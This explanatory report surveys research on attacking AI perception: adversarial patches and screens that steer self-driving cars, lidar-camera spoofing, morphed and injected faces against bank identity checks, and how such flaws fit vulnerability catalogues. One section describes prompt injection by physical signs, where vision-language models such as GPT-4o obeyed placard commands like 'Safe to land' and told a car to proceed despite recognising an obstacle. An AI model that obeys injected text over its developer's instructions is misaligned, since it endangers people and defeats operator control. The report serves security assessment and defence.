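The steering attacks changed the models' planned direction, but at first they didn't change the car's course. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's model aim left towards the oncoming lane, but the car drove straight on. TCP and NEAT both compare the model's planned direction with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. Both also use a PID controller, a standard feedback mechanism that turns a planned path into steering commands by continually correcting the error.

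In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, TCP's GPS rule alone made a steering attack impossible. When the researchers switched off the rule, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT kept to its lane even without the rule, probably because of its PID controller.

These modules didn't prevent the stopping attack. This may be because the GPS rule checks the car's direction, and a stationary car isn't heading the wrong way. A developer who wanted to block unnecessary stops would need a different check that still allowed necessary ones.

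*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two more advanced programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with lidar. The tests disturbed only the camera images, in three ways. The first imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's image stabiliser, the second imitated electromagnetic interference, and the third added small computed changes that create ghost objects. Each program drove a single simulated route of 1,130 metres.

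The researchers scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. A collision with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. When every frame was blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's fell from 74 to 1.5. Transfuser still completed 65% of the route, but its penalty was about what a dozen collisions with other vehicles would produce.

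When only one frame in 11 was blurry, or about two a second, Transfuser's score still dropped to 36, while Interfuser scored 70. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better results to its safety controller, which limits the actions its driving model can take. The controller also slowed the car. Even with no attack, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

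The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences are unreliable. Interfuser scored 100 under some levels of interference, better than its 74 with none. Transfuser did far worse with ghost objects in every fourth frame than in every frame. One route is not enough to rank the attacks. The researchers also edited the images directly, so they did not have to aim a loudspeaker at the camera of a moving car.

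### Leading a car to another destination

An attacker could gain more from diverting a van full of cash than from making a car crash. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to take a self-driving car to a place the attacker chose while the car kept driving normally. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead, with a screen on the back of their own car showing one of five computed patterns. These make the victim's car steer sharply left, slightly left, straight on, slightly right or sharply right.

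A rear-facing camera lets the attacker's software watch how the victim responds and correct it:

steering correction = −k₁ × (distance from the attacker's route) − k₂ × (heading error)

The software then displays the pattern closest to that correction. The attacker uses k₁ and k₂ to set how strongly the software reacts to each error. Much the same feedback principle protected NEAT, but here it helps the attacker. Unlike a fixed patch, which has one chance to influence the car, the screen can keep compensating as the car steers back toward its own route.

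In CARLA, the attack took the victim to within 6 metres of the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving programs, SimLingo and a version of TCP. It worked less often on routes with more junctions. When the researchers varied the weather and light on one route, the attack failed to control the car fully in three of 14 conditions, twice because heavy rain blurred the patterns and once because glare from a low sun changed the screen's colours. A filter that smooths unusually sharp areas of the picture reduced the successes on short routes from 13 of 14 to 9, but in four of the five failures the victim still covered at least 98% of the attacker's route.

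Sun and colleagues steered TCP surprisingly easily, given that Wong and colleagues couldn't steer it at all without switching off its GPS rule. The two groups used different versions of TCP and different kinds of attack. Sun and colleagues describe a PID controller in their version but mention no GPS rule. If it lacked one, that would explain much of the difference. A control run with an ordinary advert on the screen would also help explain the result, because some driving programs may tend to follow the car in front whatever the screen shows.

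The physical test was much more modest. Indoors, a model car whose software tried to drive straight followed another model car with a phone on its back displaying the patterns. The left-turn pattern changed the following car's average steering angle from about 1 degree right to 20 degrees left, and the right-turn pattern changed it to 13 degrees right. The patterns therefore still worked through a real screen and camera, but the model car had no route or destination to be diverted from. A taxi operator could detect the full attack by comparing each car's position with its planned route, since the first wrong turn would show up within seconds.

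Other tests on model cars assume that the attacker has already broken in. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compared five types of attack on small cars driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. In four of them, the attacker could already alter pictures, commands or timing inside the car, and an attacker with that access has little need to fool a camera. In the fifth, a projector cast false lane lines onto the floor. The car steered towards them, and its computer showed no sign of a problem because it was processing the pictures normally.

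### When a sign gives the car an order

SimLingo contains a vision-language model, and such models add another weakness because they can follow written instructions. The model converts the camera picture and the developer's written prompt into the same kind of internal representation, then passes them to a language model that writes the answer. The language model learned from text to follow written instructions, and it cannot reliably distinguish the developer's prompt from a stranger's words on a placard.

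Security researchers call this prompt injection, and here an attacker can do it just by holding up a sign. UC Santa Cruz (2026) notes that people had previously treated prompt injection as a purely digital problem, in which an attacker enters text into a chatbot.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing the words and colours of such signs. One language model proposes short commands, tries them on the target model and uses the results to improve them. A search program then looks for the best combination of command, text colour and background. The attacker doesn't need the target's parameters, but must know the developer's prompt and be able to query the model beforehand.

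The researchers tested the signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model, and InternVL2.5, an open one. One task used DriveLM, a driving program that asks the model a series of questions about six camera pictures before choosing an action. In another, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In the third, a model car the researchers had built faced a vehicle blocking its way, so the right command was to stop. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted. For the first two tasks, it covers only pictures the researchers hadn't used to design the signs.

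| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, still pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing, still pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Model car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Model car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The signs worked much better on GPT-4o, which the researchers attribute to its better ability to read text. InternVL2.5 often made the attacker's choice even with no sign present, so the attack accounts for only about 18 percentage points of its 51.3% on DriveLM.

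The best-known figures from this work are 81.8% for DriveLM, which comes from the pictures used to design the signs, and The Decoder's 68.1% for unsafe drone landings. The paper gives 72.8% for the corresponding drone test, perhaps because the two used different versions of the results. In a closed-loop simulation, where the drone kept taking new pictures as it flew, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. None of the DriveLM results involved a moving car, and the percentages for the model car come from commands the AI model generated for photographs taken by the car's camera.

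GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it noticed the danger. In one case it identified the vehicle ahead and mentioned the collision risk, but told the car to go because the sign suggested that this was safe. A better detector would not have helped, since the model had already detected the obstacle.

The wording mattered most. For the drone landing, a badly chosen phrase worked only 6% of the time on GPT-4o, even in the best colours. Good phrases worked 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in well-chosen ones. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix also worked in the examples shown, so an attacker could pick a language that few passers-by read.

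A developer can't solve this by making the car ignore text, because some written instructions are legitimate, such as a handwritten sign a road worker may hold up telling drivers to turn round. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. For example, a car might accept "turn left" from a placard but never treat one as proof that a crossing is empty.

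It is unclear how far this applies to driverless taxis. In December 2025, Waymo described a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, as the part of its driving software that interprets rare and complicated scenes. A faster component combines camera, lidar and radar data. Both contribute to the car's planned path, which Waymo then checks separately. No one has published a test of written commands on these cars. The results for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 can't be used to estimate the risk for Waymo, because both models date from 2024 and neither was trained specifically for driving. An assessor should ask the operator whether text in view can change the car's path, and which part of the system can overrule that change.

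### Whether several sensors protect a car

A car with cameras, lidar and radar may be harder to fool than one with cameras alone, depending on how it combines the sensors and what the attacker wants.

If a car always brakes when both sensors detect an obstacle, or always when either does, adding a second sensor makes one kind of attack harder and another easier. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of fooling the camera and an independent 30% chance of fooling the lidar. If the car brakes only for obstacles that both sensors detect, making it brake for a phantom obstacle requires fooling both, which happens 9% of the time. Hiding a real obstacle requires fooling only one, which happens 51% of the time. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor detects, these figures swap.

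Real systems usually combine the data in more complicated ways, and the test results are mixed. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on cars with several sensors. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that earlier lidar spoofing attacks, which worked on lidar-only software, failed against software that combined lidar with a camera, because the false points had no matching object in the camera picture.

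The same researchers then found a way round this. A camera is good at measuring direction and poor at measuring distance, so they placed the false lidar points in line with a real car but at a different distance. The camera confirmed a car in that direction, and the combined system put it in the wrong place. They named this the frustum attack, after the cone-like region of space that corresponds to an area of the picture. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack compromised three designs that use lidar alone and three that add a camera, and that it evaded three specialised defences. These were tests of perception software, so they don't show how often a real car would crash.

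Two earlier results are also evidence against relying on extra sensors. Blurred camera pictures badly disrupted Transfuser's driving even though its lidar was working normally. False lidar data made the military-style vehicle drive into an obstacle, although its cameras had not been tampered with. The lidar researchers think their vehicle relied heavily on lidar for the shape and position of obstacles. A second sensor can't correct the first if the software gives it too little weight. Transfuser feeds all its data into one learned model, so bad pictures can affect everything the model computes.

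Several cameras offer even less independence, because one pattern can fool them all. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi with printed camouflage and photographed it with a multi-camera rig. Models that hadn't been used to design the camouflage lost an average of 51% of the detections they made when the car had normal paint. Most of these models belonged to the same family as the one used in the design, which probably made them easier to fool. The test covered only detection, and no car drove using the results.

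*SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, warns that attackers can exploit agreement between sensors. Its simulated example combines infrared light aimed at the camera with false lidar echoes, so that both sensors report the same false object. A system that relies on agreement could be more confident in that object than in one reported by a single sensor. But the attack requires close coordination, and the review found little real-world testing of perception attacks.

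Extra sensors do little to protect the example car from a false speed limit. Lidar and radar can measure where a sign stands but cannot read the number on it. A stored map is more useful because it is a separate source for the speed limit, although it may be out of date when roadworks begin.

An assessor can learn more by testing a car's sensors than by counting them. The manufacturer can replace the data from one sensor at a time with false data and record whether the car brakes, swerves or carries on. The manufacturer should test false data that adds phantom obstacles as well as false data that hides real ones, since a system may handle only one of these well.

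## Judging a bank's remote identity check

Because the applicant supplies the camera, the document and the face, the bank has to work out from data alone whether a real person is holding a genuine document that belongs to them.

### From document to decision

Opening an account usually starts with the document check, which includes comparing the printed details with the machine-readable lines. The face match and the liveness check follow, although suppliers vary the order. A risk score then combines the results with other information, such as whether the same phone has already been used to open several accounts. Finally, a decision rule opens the account, rejects the applicant or passes the case to staff.

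The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, set three goals for remote identity checks. The face must be live and untampered, the document must be genuine and in the applicant's possession, and the face must match the document. A fraudster can often meet some of these goals without trickery and only has to fake the rest.

| What the fraudster submits | Why the other checks pass | What has to stop him |
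|---|---|---|
| A stolen document and his own face | The document is genuine and his face is live | Face match |
| A stolen document with his own portrait pasted in, and his own face | His face is live and matches the portrait | Document check |
| A stolen document, and a mask or screen showing its owner | The document is genuine and the fake resembles the owner | Liveness check |
| A stolen document and an injected video of its owner | As above, and there is no mask or screen to detect | Injection detection |

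Even an excellent face matcher does not stop a fraudster who pastes his own portrait into an identity document, because his face matches the portrait. An assessor should therefore examine each check separately, since one weak check can be enough to let a fraudster in.

The document check is often that weak point. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US standards agency's requirements for identity checks. It allows automated document software to accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. As in the earlier payoff example, fraud can stay profitable even when a bank stops 90% of attempts, so software that only just met the guidelines might not deter forgers if the bank relied on it alone. The guidelines also require providers to confirm the applicant's details, which should stop some of the remaining forgeries.

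Software for validating identity documents performed poorly in a 2025 test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one of seven systems met the target for catching forgeries, another met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none met both. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and the results may not hold for others, such as European passports, so a bank has good reason to ask its supplier for equivalent figures on the documents its customers use.

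### What a false-match rate measures

A face matcher has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the cut-off, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100.

Suppose a supplier compares a million random pairs of strangers, and 100 pairs score above the bank's cut-off of 0.75. The false match rate is 1 in 10,000, so the matcher meets the requirement. A fraudster who submitted his own face with randomly chosen stolen documents would need about 10,000 attempts to get one account. At 20 euros per attempt, that would cost 200,000 euros.

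Suppose the fraudster makes 100 pictures, each designed to match a particular document, and 60 of them score above 0.75. His success rate is 60%, or 6,000 times the supplier's false match rate. Both figures are correct, because the supplier measured how often random strangers match. Adding his 100 pictures to the supplier's test would have raised the measured rate only from 0.010% to 0.016%.

These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon's face matcher shows that real numbers can differ as much.

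A fraudster may not need to alter a picture. With 10,000 stolen documents, he can compare the portraits with his own face on his own computer and, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, expect to find one that matches. He would probably need fewer if the documents belonged to people of his own sex, age and ancestry.

DHS also tested selfie matching on consumer smartphones with 1,632 volunteers, as Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports. Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum threshold and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Paravision, one of the five vendors, describes its result in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. If its account is right, the other 15 systems missed the look-alike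 goal, including some that did very well on everything else. A bank should ask for a look-alike result as well as the usual false match rate.

### Why one face can match two people

Researchers call a blended face image, like those in the ABN AMRO case, a morph. It works because the cut-off has to allow for differences between two photographs of the same person, such as age, lighting and glasses. A morph can be close enough to each of the two people blended in it to match both.

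Many face matchers convert each face into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. The similarity between two faces is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose two people have a similarity of s, and a blended face has an arrow exactly halfway between theirs. The angle from the blend to each person is half the angle between the two people, so the blend's similarity to each of them is:

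√((1 + s)/2)

If s is 0.2, a direct comparison of the two people falls far below the cut-off of 0.75. But each of them has a similarity of √0.6, or about 0.77, to the blend, so both would match it.

A perfect blend passes a cut-off T whenever the similarity s between the two people is at least 2T² − 1. At a cut-off of 0.75, s needs to be only 0.125. Raising the cut-off to 0.80 increases this to 0.28, so the fraudster has to find someone who looks a little more like him. But the bank would also reject honest customers who score between 0.75 and 0.80.

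The formula gives the best result a fraudster could get. Real blended pictures won't fall exactly halfway between two faces, and commercial products may score on a different scale. Still, the formula shows why a bank can't solve the problem just by raising its cut-off a little.

A morphed selfie still has to pass the liveness check, but a fraudster who morphs the document portrait can show his own live face, which matches the blended portrait. The ABN AMRO fraudster used both kinds of morph. His document morphs were forgeries that a good document check might have caught, but a passport office that accepts a morph as an application photo will print it in a genuine passport, leaving no forgery for the document check to detect.

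### Pictures that never passed through the camera

Unlike a presentation attack, an injection attack doesn't depend on what the phone's camera captures. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), gives the example of a deepfake video that reaches the bank through a fake webcam.

Software that detects masks and screens looks for traces of a physical fake. A photographed screen may show glare or fine stripes, a print is flat, and a mask lacks the texture of skin. An injected video has none of these traces because no camera photographed a mask or screen. A detector that looks only for such traces can work as designed and still accept the video.

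Temoshok and colleagues point out that liveness checks still make injection harder, since the fraudster has to insert the video into the data stream and also make it look live. They add that this protection doesn't cover every case.

Banks can buy good protection against masks and screens if they choose carefully. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems in the 2025 DHS test had an error rate of 0%. In an earlier DHS test, four systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median error rate on screens and printouts in that test was 2%, but one system's was 88%, and error rates varied significantly between phone models. Both tests covered only presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows something fake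 to the camera, so even the 0% is weak evidence about injected video.

Older liveness checks asked applicants to blink or turn their heads, which a printed photograph can't do. But in 2022, Li and colleagues showed at the USENIX Security conference that a single photograph could be enough to make an animated face that got past representative commercial liveness services (recounted in Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026, *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*). That result is now mainly of historical interest, because both the services and the fakes have changed. Today's face-swap software can replace a face during a live call.

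The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) assesses the capabilities of 17 face-swap tools and eight camera-injection tools that people discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swap tools could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a video check. Six of the 17 preserved subtle expressions, and two had features for blending faces in poor light. About 11 were meant for entertainment and similar creative uses.

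The eight injection tools were more directly relevant to fraud. Five were commercial products priced from about $10 to $3,000, and three were free. Most had trouble keeping in time with random instructions. Some could get past checks in a web browser, but they generally failed against modern checks built into an app, which can test whether someone has tampered with the phone.

The review usefully describes what was on offer, but a bank can't use it to estimate how often an attack would succeed. The findings on face-swap tools come entirely from the tools' own websites and documentation, which may exaggerate, and the researchers didn't test the tools. The collection ended in April 2025, so newer tools may be considerably better. A subheading in Infosecurity Magazine's *World Economic Forum*, a news article about the review, states that current face-swap tools bypass KYC protections, which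 goes further than the evidence.

### Asking the applicant to move

A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so a fraudster can easily obey an instruction to turn his head. The instruction can still help the bank, because an unusual pose may cause visible errors in the fake face. A detector can then look for those errors while the applicant moves.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 in which software replaced their face with someone else's. The researchers used two face-swap programs and injected the output in place of the camera's picture. Every session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face.

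The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 while they moved. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector had not trained on fakes from either program, so this is good evidence that movement can expose fakes it hasn't seen.

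Turning or leaning the head gave some of the highest detection scores, while smiles and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder to detect, reducing the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. This may be because the program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face, but the researchers didn't test the program with that feature switched off. A bank that chose its instructions a few years ago may now be asking for some actions that make fakes harder to detect.

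Genuine users also responded faster, taking a median of 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-swap programs. Used alone to detect face swaps, delay gave an AUC of only 0.732, and a faster computer could shrink the gap.

The complete system accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rates could easily be very different. Even if all 72 attacks had been independent, the result would be consistent with a true acceptance rate of nearly 10%. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. A bank couldn't use the 2.8% to predict its losses, but it could repeat the experiment with more people and current software.

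### Checking the camera and the phone

A bank can try to find out whether the picture came from a real camera, rather than analysing the face in it. Fraudsters often inject video through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a web page requests changes to the camera's settings and records the response. Real hardware tends to respond differently from a program, but no single difference is reliable, so the method uses a model trained to combine many of them.

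The dataset contained 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and a fifth of it was kept for testing. The model's AUC was above 0.9, but it rejected so many honest users that it would be hard to use alone. The last column shows how many of 10,000 honest applicants would be rejected at these rates.

| Attacks accepted | Honest users rejected | Rejected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 1,460 |
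| 1% | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 9,170 |

The strictest result, 91.7%, is the least certain because it depends heavily on one or two unusual cases. A fifth of the 2,812 attacks is about 562, and 0.1% of that is about half an attack.

Few banks would want to turn away one honest customer in seven, as the first setting does, though Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe it as balanced, with good usability. Their recommendation to use the model as one layer among several is more reasonable. They also report that training on more data noticeably improved it. But the model only covers virtual cameras, so a fraudster who overwrites the data elsewhere in the phone or browser would avoid it.

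Rantahalvari and colleagues looked for signs of a fake selfie in data from the phone's motion sensors. Someone who takes a selfie usually raises the phone, holds it fairly still and then lowers it, so a phone that lies on a table during a supposed selfie is suspicious. The researchers recorded 375 genuine selfies from 30 people and trained their models only on genuine movements.

They then tried three substitutes for real attacks. In six recordings, the phone sat on a table or mount in front of another screen, and the two best methods detected all six. In 11 recordings, someone held the phone and pointed it at a screen, and the method with the lowest overall error missed 18%. Finally, they shifted the moment of the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds in 18 genuine recordings, to imitate the delays that injection might cause. The same method missed 78% of these, and every method missed at least 68%.

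None of these tests used real injected video. All the genuine selfies came from seated people using one model of phone, so it is also unclear how many honest customers the method would reject in other conditions, such as standing on a train. A fraudster can also hold a real phone normally while software on it replaces the video, so the motion data would be genuine. Motion data could still help a bank catch racks of phones, or computers emulating phones, without asking applicants to do anything extra.

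### Comparing the video with the document portrait

A bank has a portrait of the person the applicant claims to be, which most deepfake detectors lack. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses this portrait to look for small changes in identity during a video. The software converts the face in each frame into a list of numbers, as a face matcher does. It then calculates each frame's difference from the neighbouring frame and from the portrait, and a neural network checks these differences for patterns that suggest a fake.

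The detector's AUC was 95.7% on videos from the collection that supplied its training data, but fell to between 76% and 85% on three other collections. At an AUC of 80%, a detector comparing a random genuine video with a random fake would rate the genuine one as more suspicious about one time in five. Fraudsters choose their own software, so the lower figures are a better guide to what a bank could expect.

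The portrait may not have helped much. On the original collection, adding it raised the AUC by only about one percentage point. On the other collections, the method did much better than an earlier method that didn't use a portrait, but it also used a stronger face-recognition model. With a weaker model, its AUC on those collections fell to between 51% and 58%, close to guessing.

Another detector, which used no portrait, did better than the portrait method on two of the three other collections and about equally well on the third, but it was much more sensitive to poor picture quality. Heavy blurring reduced its AUC on one collection by 29 points, compared with 4 points for the portrait method. This matters at a bank because applicants use all kinds of phones and a fraudster can blur the picture on purpose.

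Comparing a customer's video with the portrait on an identity document assumes that the portrait is genuine. If a fraudster has pasted his own face onto the document, or a morph that blends his face with the holder's, the software compares the video with the wrong portrait. A bank can reduce this risk by taking the digitally signed portrait from a passport's chip.

### From separate checks to one decision

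Weak checks can be useful together, but how useful depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are injection attacks and 9,900 are honest. It uses both the virtual-camera detector, at its most lenient setting, and the gesture system. Assume that the published error rates hold there and that the two systems err independently.

If the bank rejects anyone who triggers either alarm, fewer than one of the 100 attacks is likely to get through, but the bank turns away about 2,400 honest customers. If it rejects only people who trigger both, it turns away about 160 honest customers, and 12 or 13 attacks get through. The bank could instead have staff review everyone who triggers exactly one alarm. Staff would have to check more than 2,200 applications to find about 12 attacks, and they may become less careful after seeing 100 honest customers in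 a row.

The independence assumption probably overstates how well the bank's checks work. A fraudster with good software and a fast computer may be harder for both systems to detect, and blurry video from an old phone may cause several checks to reject the same honest customer.

This is why information from outside the picture is valuable in the risk score. The bank can look for several applications from one phone or network, or for a phone whose location doesn't fit the applicant's address. The World Economic Forum reports that fraudsters respond by changing devices and hiding their network addresses so that their applications seem unrelated. This makes each attempt more expensive, even when it succeeds.

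The decision rule should also compare the evidence from different checks. A simple rule that sent contradictions to staff could have caught the mismatched passport and selfie at ABN AMRO, even without better deepfake detection.

### What a certificate covers

Suppliers often advertise that an independent laboratory has tested their product against a standard. Four documents matter most for a bank, and each covers only part of the process.

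ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, sets out how to test defences against presentation attacks and how to report the results. It doesn't set a pass mark, so a product tested against it may still be poor. Temoshok and colleagues add the requirement that fewer than 7% of impostor presentation attacks succeed. The standard also leaves out injection. A related ISO document identifies nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system, but the 30107 series covers only what people present to the camera or other sensor.

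CEN/TS 18099 was written to fill this gap. It describes how a laboratory should test injection defences and rate the difficulty of each attack, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment required. It does not cover presentation attacks, so a bank needs tests for both kinds of attack. It also excludes cryptographic protections and fakes that the system rejects only for poor image quality.

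CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years from 2024, and it is still in use. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), became a valid standard in February 2026. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is being developed from the European text.

ETSI TS 119 461 covers the whole process of establishing someone's identity, from collecting evidence to recording the result. The current version is ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), and a European standard based on it was still a draft in July 2026, according to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*. ETSI TS 119 461 relies on the other standards for its biometric tests. To meet the higher of its two levels, a provider needs high-level certification against injection attacks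 and a comparable assessment against presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. ETSI wrote the document for companies that issue digital signatures and certificates, like the one the Murcia suspect allegedly deceived. A bank's supplier may mention the standard without meeting its higher level.

The US guidelines, NIST SP 800-63A-4, became final in July 2025. They require providers to use technical controls against injection, such as detecting virtual cameras, and to check all submitted pictures and videos for signs of manipulation. Providers must also record how often their software misses fakes in testing and give that figure to client organisations on request. But the guidelines set no maximum miss rate, so a provider could comply while missing many fakes. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies.

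Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection attack during 40 days of independent testing while rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. This is a much better combination than the research systems achieved, but a bank should ask how many different attacks the laboratory tried. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 1%. Three hundred attempts with the same face-swap program are not independent, and they are little evidence of how the product would handle a program released the following month.

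The bank should also check which version of the product the laboratory tested, and whether it was the app or the web page. A certificate for the app is poor evidence about the security of the web page, where the injection tools in the World Economic Forum's review had more success. If applicants can choose between the two, a fraudster will choose the weaker one.

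## Comparing the risk with conventional software vulnerabilities

Carmakers and banks already have a routine for handling flaws in ordinary software. Someone reports a flaw to the supplier, the supplier writes a patch, and customers install it. Each flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The separate Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and many companies use the score to help decide what to fix first.

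The routine for handling conventional software vulnerabilities works best when a flaw has a supplier, a vulnerable version and a fixed version. A weakness in what an image model has learned often has no fixed version, and if all such models share the weakness, it has no single supplier either.

### Seven questions about a flaw

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This covers both coding mistakes and an image model's misreading of a stop sign with tape on it. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on how people use a system. Just as buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented, image models had none involving stickers on stop signs until cars began using them to read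 signs.

The table compares a typical software flaw with a typical weakness in an image model.

| Question | Software flaw | Weakness in an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | In code, configuration or design that an engineer can point to | In what the model learned, with no faulty line of code |
| What access does an attacker need? | A route to the vulnerable code, often over a network | Control over what the camera records or what the applicant uploads |
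| Does it work every time? | Often, once the attacker has adapted the attack to the target | At a rate that varies with distance, light, the camera and the face |
| How far does one discovery spread? | To every unpatched copy the attacker can reach | To every copy of the model, but a sign affects only cars that pass it |
| How do people find and record it? | By testing or reading code, usually with a CVE number | By measuring failure rates, usually without a CVE number |
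| Can the supplier patch it? | Usually, and often completely | Usually only in part |
| What does the attacker gain? | Sometimes control of the whole computer | Usually one wrong decision at a time |

Most of these tendencies have exceptions. For example, a misconfigured server is a conventional flaw that seldom gets a CVE number, and a backdoor in a model can work almost every time.

Conventional software and image models differ more than the table suggests in how researchers establish that a flaw exists. A researcher can prove an ordinary software flaw with one demonstration, such as a web request that makes a server run a command it should have refused. But every image model makes some mistakes, so one misread sign proves little. If a car misreads 1% of ordinary signs, a researcher who tries 100 stickers that have no effect, once each, should still expect about one misreading. Three misreadings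 in three attempts with the same sticker would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that happening by chance is one in a million if the attempts are independent.

Reports of problems with a model are harder to handle than reports of software flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out that they have to meet a threshold of statistical validity, which the usual procedure for reporting software flaws doesn't require. A carmaker can reasonably ask for more test runs if it receives a video of one misread sign, but it should start on a fix if it receives a remote command that works on its cars.

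### A vulnerability in the learning method

In March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163 on neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The note treats misclassification as a vulnerability of the method itself. An attacker who can influence what such a network classifies can, with enough effort, make it give a wrong answer they choose.

The closest precedent is a weakness in an encryption method. When researchers break the method, every product that uses it has the same weakness, however carefully its programmers worked. CERT/CC notified no vendors about vulnerability note VU#425163 because the note doesn't describe any particular product.

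Taken literally, the formal statement in the note is too strong. It describes an altered image that differs from the original by less than an arbitrary amount ε but gets a different label. In the linear stop-sign model described earlier, changing each of the 10,000 pixels by ε lowers the score by at most 100ε. The sign's score of 0.5 therefore stays positive for any ε below 0.005, so changes that small cannot reverse the decision. The practical claim is more defensible, because a change of 0.005 is only a little over one of the 255 brightness steps, too small for anyone to notice.

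CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, and the layered protection that any exposed software needs. It rejected defences that preprocess the image or hide the gradient, because they fail against an attacker who expects them.

The note lists a severity score of 0 because CERT/CC left every field in the scoring form unset. The fields cover, among other things, how the attacker reaches the target and how much damage a successful attack does. No single answer holds for every neural network, so the 0 does not measure the risk. Someone who reads only the score might still conclude that the vulnerability is harmless, and a company that sorts its vulnerabilities by score would rank this one last.

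### What a CVE number would change

The paper by Spring and colleagues, who include three of the note's four authors, explores what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers. They first score a reasonable worst case, in which the attacker works over a network, needs no login or help from a user, can automate the attack, and can make a car change lanes and crash. The score is 10.0, the maximum.

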